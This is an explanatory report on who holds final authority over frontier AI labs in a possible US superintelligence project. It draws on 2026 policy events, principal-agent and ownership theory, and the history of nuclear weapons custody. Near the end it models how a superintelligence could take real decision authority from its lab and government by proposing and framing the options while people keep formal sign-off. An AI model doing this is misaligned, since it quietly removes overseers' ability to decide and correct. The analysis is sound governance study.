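# Government final authority over frontier AI labs in a national superintelligence project

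## What is a national superintelligence project, and what would final authority over it mean?

A national superintelligence project is a state-led effort to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI system much more capable than humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The government could do the work in its own facilities or direct private companies that do it. In the United States, a few companies hold most of the know-how, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are called frontier labs because they train the most capable models. The best-known proposals therefore keep the labs' staff working on the system, and usually running it.

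Final authority is the right and the practical ability to make the last decision on how the system is trained, used, changed, shared or stopped. It determines whose decision counts when the government and the lab disagree. The design of any project has to address both the risk that the government pays for a system someone else controls and the risk that a government with final authority abuses it.

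### Making and running a frontier model

A frontier model consists of an enormous set of numbers, called weights, that start with arbitrary values. During training, computers use the weights to predict what comes next in text and other data, compare the predictions with what actually comes next, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training on trillions of words, the model can make useful predictions. The weights are stored as a very large file, and anyone who has that file and enough computing power can run the model, whether or not the company that trained it agrees.

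Computing power is the largest physical part of the project. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, a developer needs AI chips, a steady supply of electricity, and cooling to keep the hardware from overheating, all of which come together in a data center. Harris and Harris think a secure site for superintelligence might need about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Labs rent much of their capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon, so a third party often owns the building where the model runs.

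After this first stage, a model is good at continuing text but follows instructions badly. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and reward it for completing tasks. This later training determines much of its behavior, including what it refuses and how it handles conflicting instructions. Developers then add filters and monitoring. The same weights can become quite different products. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note for clients. Mythos 5 has certain safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it to far fewer customers.

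At present, the lab's employees nearly always decide which training run gets the chips, which behavior to reward, how to set the filters, which customers get access, whether to copy the weights to another site, and whether to shut the service down when something goes wrong.

### Where the idea came from

People in Silicon Valley had talked about a government project for years before the idea reached a wide audience in June 2024. That month Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had recently fired, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays on where AI was heading. Its chapter *The Project* forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as people across all intellectual work, a step short of ASI.) Aschenbrenner pictured Congress appropriating trillions of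 dollars for chips and power, the leading labs merging "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location.

Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would be a decisive military technology, so a chief executive should no more command it than command the nuclear arsenal. He also thought that no startup could keep the weights from Chinese intelligence, and that competing companies would struggle to slow down together when safety called for it. He conceded that the government might do the job badly, citing the slow start of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner called his main claim a prediction, not a recommendation, though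 he spent most of the chapter on why the project is necessary.

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of economic relations with China, endorsed the idea. The letter that opens its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) went to the leaders of both chambers of Congress on November 19. MeriTalk reported that the first of the commission's 32 recommendations was for lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The recommendation was not binding, but it moved the idea from essays into the papers that congressional staff read.

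Neither Aschenbrenner nor the commission had worked out how such a project would run. Harris and Harris spent a year on that question and published their findings in April 2025. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. They concluded that the labs' security was too poor for the stakes, that nobody had solved the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence, and that a project would put extraordinary power in a few hands and so would need checks from the start. Their evidence is hard to weigh because most of the interviewees are anonymous and they blacked out whole paragraphs, so readers must take the more alarming claims about espionage on trust.

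Harris and Harris also disagree with Aschenbrenner about funding. He expects Congress to pay, but they doubt that it could cover the whole cost. They put the big cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending for 2025 at $300 billion, almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending, and a project with proper security would cost more. They propose letting private investors earn returns from some of what the project produces. The source of funding affects final authority because a government that pays for everything can probably dictate terms more easily than one that needs outside investors to stay.

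### What exists in December 2026

The United States has no publicly known national superintelligence project as of December 2026, although several government efforts have names or have drawn comparisons that suggest otherwise.

In September 2026 the Trump administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence in general, so using the phrase in an official title does not commit the government to building ASI. President Trump then announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its members coordinate federal policy and have 120 days to send the president a report on AI risks and standards. Neither the task force nor the separate White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, is a project to build a model. CNA's *US administration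 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that six companies have agreed under the accord to hire outside auditors and set up internal controls.

The closest thing to a state-led program is the Genesis Mission, which the government launched in November 2025 and one news agency compared to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department and 17 national laboratories are using it to build an AI platform for scientific research. CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* puts the mission's budget at $1 billion, half of it from Japan. That is about a third of one percent of the $300 billion that Harris and Harris cite for the cloud companies.

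Everyone whom Harris and Harris consulted on the point agreed that a superintelligence site's energy footprint would be too large to hide from adversaries. This is a decent argument against the idea that a full-sized project could be kept secret, but a weaker one when applied to classified work on machines that a lab or cloud company already runs.

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review in mid-2026, judged that the United States was not close to formal nationalization but that soft nationalization was already under way. In soft nationalization, the government gains increasing control through regulation, contracts and other means while the owners stay the same. The article expected this to advance in stages, from reporting and testing, to conditions on release, to classified work inside the labs, with an outright takeover only after a crisis. Senator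 Marsha Blackburn has mentioned "potential nationalization" in a draft bill, which the article interpreted as contingency planning.

### Owning, running and having the last word

Debate about a national project tends to focus on whether the government should nationalize the labs. That is mostly a question about ownership, meaning legal title to the company, the buildings or the weights. Ownership is separate from operational control, which is the day-to-day power to train, run, modify and switch off the system. Whoever has the necessary access and expertise holds that power. A party can have final authority without ownership or operational control.

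The proposals leave open who would own the labs. Aschenbrenner suggested that the labs might work as private companies under contract to the Pentagon, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and did not think the project had to be literal nationalization. Harris and Harris mention outright nationalization, contracts, and an arm's-length relationship in which the government offers money or infrastructure, but don't choose among them. Most of the specialists they spoke to, including some inside government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day.

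A government can own part of a lab without having much control over it. Trump has shown interest in government equity stakes in the leading labs, and his administration already holds one in the chipmaker Intel. A minority stake like this would bring dividends and perhaps some influence, but the lab's own engineers would still run everything.

For more than two weeks in June 2026, the US government had the final say over who could use two AI models it neither owned nor ran. On June 12, it issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company considered the weakness narrow and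 no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it complied the same day by cutting off every customer. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30.

### Six decisions and who makes them

An article in the Cairo Review proposes replacing talk of nationalization with more exact questions about custody (physical and technical possession of the weights and the computers that run them), release, access and "ultimate decision rights". Separating these rights helps because the answer to who has final authority differs from one to the next. Six of them cover most of what a government and a lab could dispute.

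Two recent White House actions bear on who holds final authority over frontier AI labs. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary 30-day window in which the government can test advanced models before release. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a measure for innovation and cyber defense. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model. Later that month, Gold reported, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners.

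| Decision right | What its holder decides | Who holds it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | Whether to commit chips, data and staff to a new model | The lab, which needs no federal license |
| Release | When a model goes out, and to how many people | The lab, after a voluntary government test; officials sometimes press for limits |
| Use | Who may use the model, and for what | The lab, through its terms of service; the government can bar groups of users, as in June 2026 |
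| Modify | Whether to retrain the model or change its safeguards | The lab, almost alone |
| Transfer | Who else receives the weights or access to them | The lab, within export controls |
| Stop | Whether to end a training run or switch the model off | The lab, or the cloud company that hosts it; the government has to order one of them to act |

The table is a simplification. The right to use a model is in open dispute when the customer is the military. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* recounts that Anthropic has refused to let its systems be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to having a vendor set such limits. Cloud companies have more influence than their place in the last row suggests. Amazon, for example, reported the weakness in Fable to the government. Transfer is the only one of the six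 that nobody can undo. Once a second party has a copy of the weights, it can use, modify and run the model itself, and an order to stop affects only the copies that someone can find.

### A test for final authority

The government has final authority over a decision if its choice takes effect within the time available, even when the lab disagrees, and the government can tell that it did. This test applies separately to each of the six rights, so a government could have final authority over release but not over training. A president who wanted to use the system against domestic opponents could pass the test as easily as a careful one.

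The condition about disagreement is there because when a lab already wants what the government wants, an outsider can't tell which of them decided. The June directive is useful evidence because Anthropic objected in public but shut off access to the models anyway. It was a fairly easy case, though, since Anthropic treated the directive as a legal order and chose to obey it. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a frontier lab refuses such an order, or complies slowly and partially. Anthropic also chose how to comply. The directive applied to foreign nationals, but the company shut out everyone because it did not try to sort customers by nationality.

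The time available depends on the decision. An evening was enough to close a public service. Someone copying the weights to another site might need only hours, so a ruling the next morning would come too late. Aschenbrenner imagined a year in which the situation shifts every week and officials have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months over ambiguous safety results, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. An agency that needed a quarter to reach a view would have the right to decide but would be too late to use it.

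Checking that an order took effect is probably the hardest condition to meet. Anyone could confirm the June shutdown by trying to log in, but very few people outside Anthropic could have confirmed that its foreign employees had lost access too. It would be similarly hard for outsiders to check that a lab had obeyed an order to halt an internal training run, retrain a model in a particular way or delete every copy of the weights. A former lab researcher told Harris and Harris that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs", and dozens of people on both sides complained to them that the labs' policy teams filter what officials hear. Those complaints date from early 2025 or before. The 30-day test window has since given officials a better view of finished models, but it opens only shortly before release, after the lab has made most of its training decisions.

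## Why can the government hold the authority while the lab makes the decisions?

Officials who first see a finished model a month before its release depend on the lab for most of what they know about it. They may have the legal right to refuse and still approve nearly everything, because they can't tell which proposals deserve a refusal. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, analyzed this problem mathematically. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. They note that a country's president has real authority over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

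### Who decides depends on who knows

In the model, the government is the principal, which holds the right to decide, and the lab is the agent, which works for the principal. They face several options, such as different ways of training or deploying a system, which look identical until someone investigates. At least one is so bad that neither would choose at random. The government learns what every option is worth with probability $E$, and the lab does so with probability $e$. Each can raise its probability by putting in more effort.

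A government that knows the options picks its favorite. A government that doesn't know them approves whatever an informed lab proposes, because the proposal is better on average than doing nothing. If neither side knows, nothing happens. The government therefore decides in $E$ of cases and the lab in $(1-E)e$ of them, although the government has formal authority every time. The payoffs to the government and the lab are:

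$$u_G = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B - g_G(E)$$

$$u_L = E\beta b + (1-E)eb - g_L(e)$$

$B$ is what the government gains from its own favorite option, $b$ is what the lab gains from its own favorite, and the $g$ terms are the costs of investigating. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how far the two sides' interests agree. $\alpha$ is the share of $B$ that the government gets, on average, when the lab's favorite goes ahead, and $\beta$ is the share of $b$ that the lab gets, on average, when the government's favorite goes ahead. In the simplest version, each side gets nothing from the other's favorite unless both want the same option, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal the probability that they do.

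The numbers below are invented. They assume that interests agree 80% of the time, and they leave out the government's cost of investigating.

| | $E$ | $e$ | Government decides | Lab decides | Nothing happens | Government's payoff (share of $B$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light oversight | 0.2 | 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% | 0.776 |
| Close oversight, lab stays active | 0.6 | 0.7 | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0.824 |
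| Close oversight, lab loses interest | 0.6 | 0.3 | 60% | 12% | 28% | 0.696 |

With light oversight, the government makes only a fifth of the decisions but still does fairly well, getting $0.2 + 0.72 \times 0.8 = 0.776$ of the best possible payoff. Its legal right to overrule the lab adds very little to this. If the government gave the lab the final decision and both sides knew as much as before, its payoff would fall only to 0.740, because the right matters only when both sides know the options and disagree about them. That happens in $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.2$, or 3.6%, of cases.

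### What closer oversight costs

The government could try to fix this by learning more, for instance by hiring technical staff, but this helps only if the lab's own knowledge doesn't fall too far as a result. In the example, tripling the government's knowledge, $E$, to 0.6 helps if the lab's knowledge stays above 0.55 and hurts if it falls below that.

A better-informed government overrules the lab more often, so the lab puts in less effort. The lab keeps investigating until the burden of a bit more effort equals the expected gain, which in the model means $(1-E)b = g_L'(e)$. As $E$ rises, the lab's preferred option goes ahead less often, so finding it is worth less. No one knows how strongly a frontier lab would react. A lab that also sells its models commercially would probably keep investigating anyway, while one that worked only for the project would have less reason to.

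This loss of initiative arises when the government second-guesses a lab's judgment, for example by choosing between two research directions that only the lab has explored. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, and closer checking makes the agent behave better. So the government should be able to check whether a lab has secured the model weights or run a required test without reducing anyone's initiative.

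Oversight can also discourage a lab from sharing the information that oversight depends on. Suppose the lab could tell officials something that would make their own investigation easier. In the model, a lab that the government can overrule gains from telling them only if $\beta$ is greater than $e$, meaning that it would do better under an informed government than by getting its own way whenever it knows the options. With $\beta$ at 0.8 and $e$ at 0.9, the lab does better by withholding the information. This fits the complaints Harris and Harris heard about the labs' policy teams, though ordinary corporate caution would look much the same from outside.

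Overload and urgency also move real authority toward the lab without changing the government's legal rights. Officials who supervise too many activities can't look into each of them. Aghion and Tirole compare urgency to sitting on a thesis jury, where outside examiners who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it. The 30-day test window puts officials in a similar position. An agent who prefers a different option from the principal might submit it late on purpose, although the delay could arouse suspicion. Having several superiors can strengthen or weaken the agent's real authority, because the agent may play them off against each other, or one of them may veto its proposal.

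Success has a similar effect. In the model, the government investigates less as the lab becomes better informed and as their interests align more closely. If a project went well for a few years, oversight would probably decline without anyone deciding to reduce it.

The 0.776 also assumes that the worst a disagreement can do to the government is make it miss a gain. Suppose that in the 20% of cases where interests differ, the lab's preferred option would do harm worth five times $B$. The average proposal is then worth $0.8 - 1.0 = -0.2$ of $B$, and the government should refuse everything it doesn't understand. The lab loses its real authority, but the project gets almost nothing done. Aghion and Tirole describe a solution in a footnote, where the principal withholds approval until the agent has ruled out the harmful option. This works only with hard information, their term for information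 the other side can verify. A lab's judgment that a system seems trustworthy is far from verifiable. Refusing also does harm if a rival country is catching up.

### Who decides what the contract left out

Authority matters mainly because the government and the lab can't write down in advance what to do in every situation. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from this problem. It divides rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights of control, which cover everything else and belong to the owner. In its example, a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies and then wants more. If the contract doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one.

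A contract for a superintelligence would have far larger gaps. It might list cyber defense, intelligence analysis and drug research, but it could not list uses that nobody has thought of, including ones the system discovers. Careful terms can narrow these gaps, but whoever owns the weights decides on any use the contract doesn't cover.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset. An owner can fire one worker and keep the rest of the business, while a customer who is unhappy with that worker can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Likewise, a government that owned the weights and the data center could remove an obstructive manager and keep the system. If it had only a service contract, it would have to put up with the manager or lose the system.

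### The case for and against public ownership

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, used the same theory to ask which services a state should run itself. Their most extreme case is selling nuclear weapons to a private company under a contract on how to use them in a war. In an emergency, the company could withhold the weapons until the government paid a huge sum, or even threaten to use them against the country. Under public ownership a general could try the same thing, but the government could fire the general on suspicion. With a company, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late. They also argue that a private contractor running foreign policy could charge the government each time it changed its mind, which happens often.

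The argument against public ownership is that it weakens the incentive to innovate. In the model, a contractor who finds a way to improve the service bargains with the government over payment and keeps half the value. A public employee keeps only $\lambda/2$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the idea's value that the government couldn't realize without that employee. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the employee gets 20% of the value. Frontier AI researchers are hard to replace, so their $\lambda$ may be fairly high, and in that case moving them into a public body would reduce innovation less than it would elsewhere in government.

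Contractors also have too strong an incentive to cut costs, because they keep the savings while the government bears the loss of quality. If a contract describes safety testing vaguely, a lab could shorten the tests without breaching the contract.

Hart and colleagues favor private suppliers for weapons, because contracts can specify how a weapon must perform and because innovation matters a great deal. They favor public ownership for the armed forces. A superintelligence resembles a weapon while the lab is developing it and an army once it works, which suggests private development followed by public ownership of the result. However, developers keep retraining their models after release, so there may be no clear point at which to transfer ownership. Competition between suppliers usually strengthens the case for private ownership, but a project that merged the leading labs, as Aschenbrenner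 pictured, would end the competition between them.

The size of the incentive problem depends partly on who else wants the product. In Hart and Moore's example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the three of them split the 240, so the chef would get 80 and doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns it, the chef bargains with the customer alone, gets 120, and learns it. A government that was the only permitted user of a superintelligence would be like the customer, so its ownership would do little harm to incentives. Today's labs sell to hundreds of millions of people, so government ownership would harm their incentives much more.

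The same logic leads Hart and Moore to conclude that no more than one party should hold a veto over an asset, since every additional holder can demand a share of the gains. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for supervising frontier labs, would however allow irreversible decisions only with "two keys". They disagree mostly because they are trying to protect different things. Hart and Moore want to encourage investment, and their model contains no disasters. Their objection seems sound for routine use of the system, but a second veto over an irreversible step is probably worth some lost investment.

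A government might own the system and promise to leave the lab alone except in emergencies. Grossman and Hart explain why the lab's staff and investors would doubt the promise. Residual rights are the powers nobody could list in advance, so an owner can't sign an enforceable commitment to use them sparingly. A reputation for restraint can help, but a superior builds one by dealing with many subordinates over time. That would be difficult in a one-off project that passes from one administration to the next.

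All of this takes the government's goals as given. In the worked example, 0.824 is better for the government than 0.776, but if the government wanted to spy on its opponents, the higher number would leave the public worse off. Hart and colleagues begin with a politician who serves society, then consider politicians who privatize too much in return for bribes and politicians who privatize too little so they can reward supporters with jobs. They don't consider a government that turns the asset on its own citizens. Public ownership would let such a government use the asset in any way that no law or contract had ruled out, and the power to fire a treacherous general on suspicion would also let it fire an honest one who refused an illegal order.

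The theory does offer one argument for letting the lab refuse some orders. Aghion and Tirole find that a principal should hand over decisions that matter a lot to the agent and on which the agent can't trust the principal. They add that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal.

### Where the models stop fitting

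Aghion and Tirole assume that a principal with formal authority "can always reverse her subordinate's decision", but a government may know what it wants and still fail to get it. *Who Can Say No?* warns that a lab facing an order to halt years of work can withdraw from its contract, restructure, or move the work to another jurisdiction. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) adds that dependence on vendors and the loss of in-house expertise make it harder for a public body to take back what it has delegated. If a government knew the best option 60% of the time but could enforce only half of those choices, it would be sure of settling only 30% of decisions.

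Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets the agent act first and steps in later only if the damage exceeds the cost of reversing it. This model fits the June shutdown of Anthropic's models reasonably well, but not a transfer of weights, which the government would need to approve beforehand.

The foundations of the ownership theory are also disputed. Schmitz, in *Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach*, notes that the theory assumes no friction after the investments are made, and shows that its central conclusions can fail if people can still shirk at that stage. Holmström (1998), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, objects that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The same objection applies to a government, which consists of a president, agencies and a legislature that may want different things. Neither criticism refutes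 the basic point about gaps in contracts, but they make precise advice about who should own what less reliable.

The largest omission from Aghion and Tirole's model is the AI itself. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds one, but as a tool that picks the principal's preferred option whenever it knows the payoffs. Even with an AI this obedient, the principal may do better with a less reliable one, because people put in less effort as the AI improves. *Friend or Foe* (2025) allows for an AI with opposing aims, but it assumes the AI is either completely aligned or completely misaligned, and it covers only a single decision.

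A superintelligence would probably know more than both the government and the lab, and it could gain real authority without disobeying anyone. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system can do this by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal sign-off. Aghion and Tirole's arithmetic extends to this case. Suppose that the government understands the options 20% of the time, the lab's staff 30% and the AI 95%, and that when the government doesn't understand them it approves what the lab proposes, and the lab does the same with the AI. The government then decides 20% of cases, the lab 24% and the AI about 53%. These numbers are invented too, but they show how a lab could lose real authority to its own system, just as the government loses it to the lab.

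## How did the United States keep control of nuclear weapons built by contractors?

Advocates of a national AI project usually cite the Manhattan Project, and it is a good precedent for this question. Companies and universities designed the first atomic bombs, made the material for them and ran the plants, but none of them had the final say over the weapons. The government kept control mainly by owning almost everything the contractors worked with. Officials then argued for two decades about who within the government should hold the finished bombs.

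### Companies at the controls

The Army's Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves, owned the plants and laboratories and hired contractors to operate them. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. Union Carbide ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford, Washington, that made plutonium.

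DuPont did not want the job. According to the Department of Energy's official history *DuPont Company*, DuPont's engineers reviewed the physics for a week and found no firm assurance that the process would work. Groves told the company that no other firm could do the work and that the outcome of the war might depend on it. The Nuclear Museum says DuPont's president agreed only after a call from President Roosevelt.

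The government paid all of DuPont's costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar, under a contract that followed a letter of intent of December 1, 1942. Critics had called DuPont a merchant of death after the First World War, and the company did not want to profit from the Second. The government also agreed to cover any losses and took every patent from the work. Other contractors gave up their inventions too. According to the Manhattan District's own history, the president directed officials to control the project through patents, and they then put a standard clause assigning inventions to the government into all new contracts and reopened old ones to add it.

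In return, DuPont insisted on "complete control" of the plutonium work. Groves was happy to agree, because this spared him from coordinating a university laboratory and an industrial company. The Chicago physicists who had developed the process now supported DuPont's engineers. DuPont had real authority over how to make the plutonium, but the Army decided what it was for. On July 13, 1945, a general signed a receipt for the plutonium for the first test explosion, formally transferring it from the Los Alamos scientists to the Army.

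But Groves could not make DuPont stay. In September 1945 the company asked him to find a replacement and said it would leave Hanford by the end of October 1946. Groves called this "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint", and the Secretary of War pleaded with DuPont's president, who refused. By the earlier test for final authority, the government lost this dispute, since its choice did not take effect once the contractor disagreed. The loss did little damage because the government owned the reactors, the plutonium and the patents, and had a year to find a new contractor, General Electric.

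A contractor that takes no profit can still set terms if the government has few alternatives. In 1950, when the government wanted new reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, it went back to DuPont. The company's president, Crawford Greenewalt, demanded full responsibility for design, construction and at least the first period of operation, along with a letter from President Truman confirming that the project mattered to national security. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the fee was again one dollar. DuPont ran the site until 1989.

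### What Congress took, and what it gave back

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* moved the whole program from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian body with five members appointed by the president. Congress made the commission the sole owner of every plant for producing fissionable material (plutonium or enriched uranium). The only exception was research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

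All the fissionable material in the country also became the commission's property, including any that a private researcher might later produce. The commission could lend it out, though never enough for a weapon, and had to recall it from anyone who misused it. The act entitled people who lost property in the transfer to just compensation, but few did, because the government had already paid for nearly everything.

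The act's rules on information went further, covering data no matter who had produced it. The act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. A scientist working alone could therefore have an idea that was secret from the start. Disclosing such data with intent to injure the United States could be punished by death. Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and generally gave inventors 60 days to report them.

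Private operators stayed on under closer supervision. Every production contract had to require the company to report on its work, accept frequent inspections, follow the commission's security rules and get permission before subcontracting. No employee could see restricted data until the FBI had investigated them. The president decided each year how much material to produce, and the commission could build bombs only with his express consent, which he had to renew at least annually. Of the six decision rights, he held the rights to start production and to transfer the product.

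Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to follow the commission's work, so the executive branch did not oversee the program alone. The committee had nine members from each chamber and its own expert staff.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies build and own reactors under license, but the government kept ownership of all the nuclear material inside them. In 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of that material too, through Public Law 88–489, which amended the statutes to cover material "whether owned by the Government or others". Weapons remained a government monopoly. The change from full public ownership to private fuel took 18 years, and at each step Congress gave up something the government already held.

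### Changing the operator and keeping the laboratory

Officials call this arrangement government-owned, contractor-operated. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Contract AT(29-1)-1106*, for the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado, has the usual terms. The government reimbursed the operator's allowable costs, paid it a fixed fee, and had the right to inspect its records. Other clauses covered government property, subcontracts and inventions.

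The Energy Department later inherited the commission's laboratories, and it still uses the arrangement at 16 of its 17 national laboratories. It pays the operator's costs plus a fee, and at most laboratories some or all of the fee depends on a yearly performance review. The operator can also lose its contract because of poor reviews. Some people now suggest the department as the owner of an AI project.

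The Department of Energy has twice replaced the operator of the Los Alamos laboratory. The University of California ran the laboratory alone from 1943 until 2006. After a series of security and management failures, the department put the contract out to competition, and the winner was a company the university had formed with the engineering firm Bechtel and other partners. In 2014 a drum of waste from the laboratory burst in an underground repository, and the department withheld about 90% of the company's fee for the year. Another operator took over in 2018.

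Most of the staff kept their jobs through both changes, and the buildings, material and secrets stayed where they were. The University of California was a partner in both of the new operators, which suggests the government found it easier to change the management than to do without an institution that knew the work. The government could change the management because the employees' careers were tied to the site rather than the contractor. Frontier lab employees work for the company and often own shares in it, so a government that dismissed the company might also lose its employees.

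### Who should hold the finished bombs

The contractors never held finished weapons, so the next fight was between the Atomic Energy Commission and the military over custody of the bombs. The president held the authority to use them throughout. The fullest account is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). It was formerly top secret, and many of its numbers are blacked out.

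In 1948 the military argued that authority over the bombs should run "straight and clean" from the president to the units that would fight, because divided control invites confusion. It also thought that crews could not rely on weapons they had never handled. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the bombs needed constant expert inspection and that soldiers could not learn to do it well enough. According to *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012), the journals of David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, show that he opposed military custody because he thought the military was far too eager to use the weapon.

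Truman sided with Lilienthal in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade. He had just sent bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs were still in the United States.

Civilian custody was already weak in practice. At a storage site called Baker, the commission had 11 employees, alongside roughly 500 military personnel who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons. In 1951 at least one commissioner considered the commission's custody "an empty concept". The design of the early bombs gave those few civilians some power. The nuclear capsule was separate from the rest of the weapon, so whoever kept the capsule could stop everyone else from using the bomb. The design also allowed a series of compromises through which the military gained custody.

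| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| July 1948 | Truman refuses to give the military custody |
| 1950 | Truman transfers bomb assemblies without capsules, first for training and then for storage overseas |
| April 1951 | Truman transfers a small number of complete weapons, which go to Guam |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower releases capsules to match the assemblies at sea and at overseas bases where the US can decide alone |
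| April 1956 | Eisenhower approves the automatic transfer of all finished weapons in a defense emergency |
| February 1959 | Eisenhower gives the military all weapons stored with its forces, leaving the commission only a reserve |
| 1966–1967 | The military gains custody of the rest |

Eisenhower approved the 1956 procedure because a practice alert the year before had exposed serious delays in authorizing transfers and notifying the people involved. Certain military commanders could declare the emergency without asking the president. The commission also agreed to withdraw its civilian custodians from ships and aircraft carrying weapons and to let military officers act as its representatives, though it formally kept custody of some of those weapons.

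By Wellerstein's figures, the military held a few dozen of about 1,000 weapons when Eisenhower took office in 1953 and 90% of about 18,000 when he left in 1961. Wellerstein attributes this shift, which no single decision caused, to the growing Soviet threat, to later commissioners who fought less hard than Lilienthal, and to new designs that sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon. He doubts that the designs made military custody unavoidable, since engineers could have kept the parts separate if civilian custody had been the priority.

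In *Guarding the guardians*, the political scientist Peter Feaver describes the period as a swing between two styles of control. Under assertive control, civilians involve themselves in the details of military operations, for example by keeping custody of the weapons. Under delegative control, they set broad limits and leave the details to officers. Feaver dates the main shift toward delegation to 1953–1958 and the return of assertive control to 1959–1962. By then, civilians had lost custody of most of the stockpile, so they needed a way to control weapons they no longer held.

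### Locks and keys

By 1960, control had become an urgent problem because American bombs were on other NATO countries' aircraft that were ready to take off within 15 minutes. The Pentagon maintained that the United States still had custody as long as no one could take a weapon without permission except by force. In some cases, that meant a single American guarding a plane. Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee thought American custody ended when the plane took off, and Senator Clinton Anderson thought it was compromised once the bomb was on the plane.

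A group from the committee toured the European bases in late 1960 and reported that the arrangements seemed to break the law. It also complained that the Pentagon had told Congress about a major policy change only after making it, although the law required the Pentagon to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee learned the details because it had the right to visit the bases and had people who knew what to look for. Its report recommended coded locks on every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

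President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans to put locks on them were under way. The National Security Archive links the decision to fears that an ally might seize a weapon and that someone mentally ill might try to fire one. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy signed *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which ordered locks for all weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program the highest national priority.

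A permissive action link, or PAL, blocks a weapon's firing mechanism until someone enters the right code. Engineers tried to build it so deep into the weapon that a thief could not bypass it. Bellovin (2004) quotes a designer who said that doing so would be very difficult. With a PAL, the president could leave a bomb with troops or allies thousands of miles away and still control whether they could detonate it.

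The two-person rule protects against a different danger, an insider acting alone. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe used a related system with two keys, one held by an American officer.

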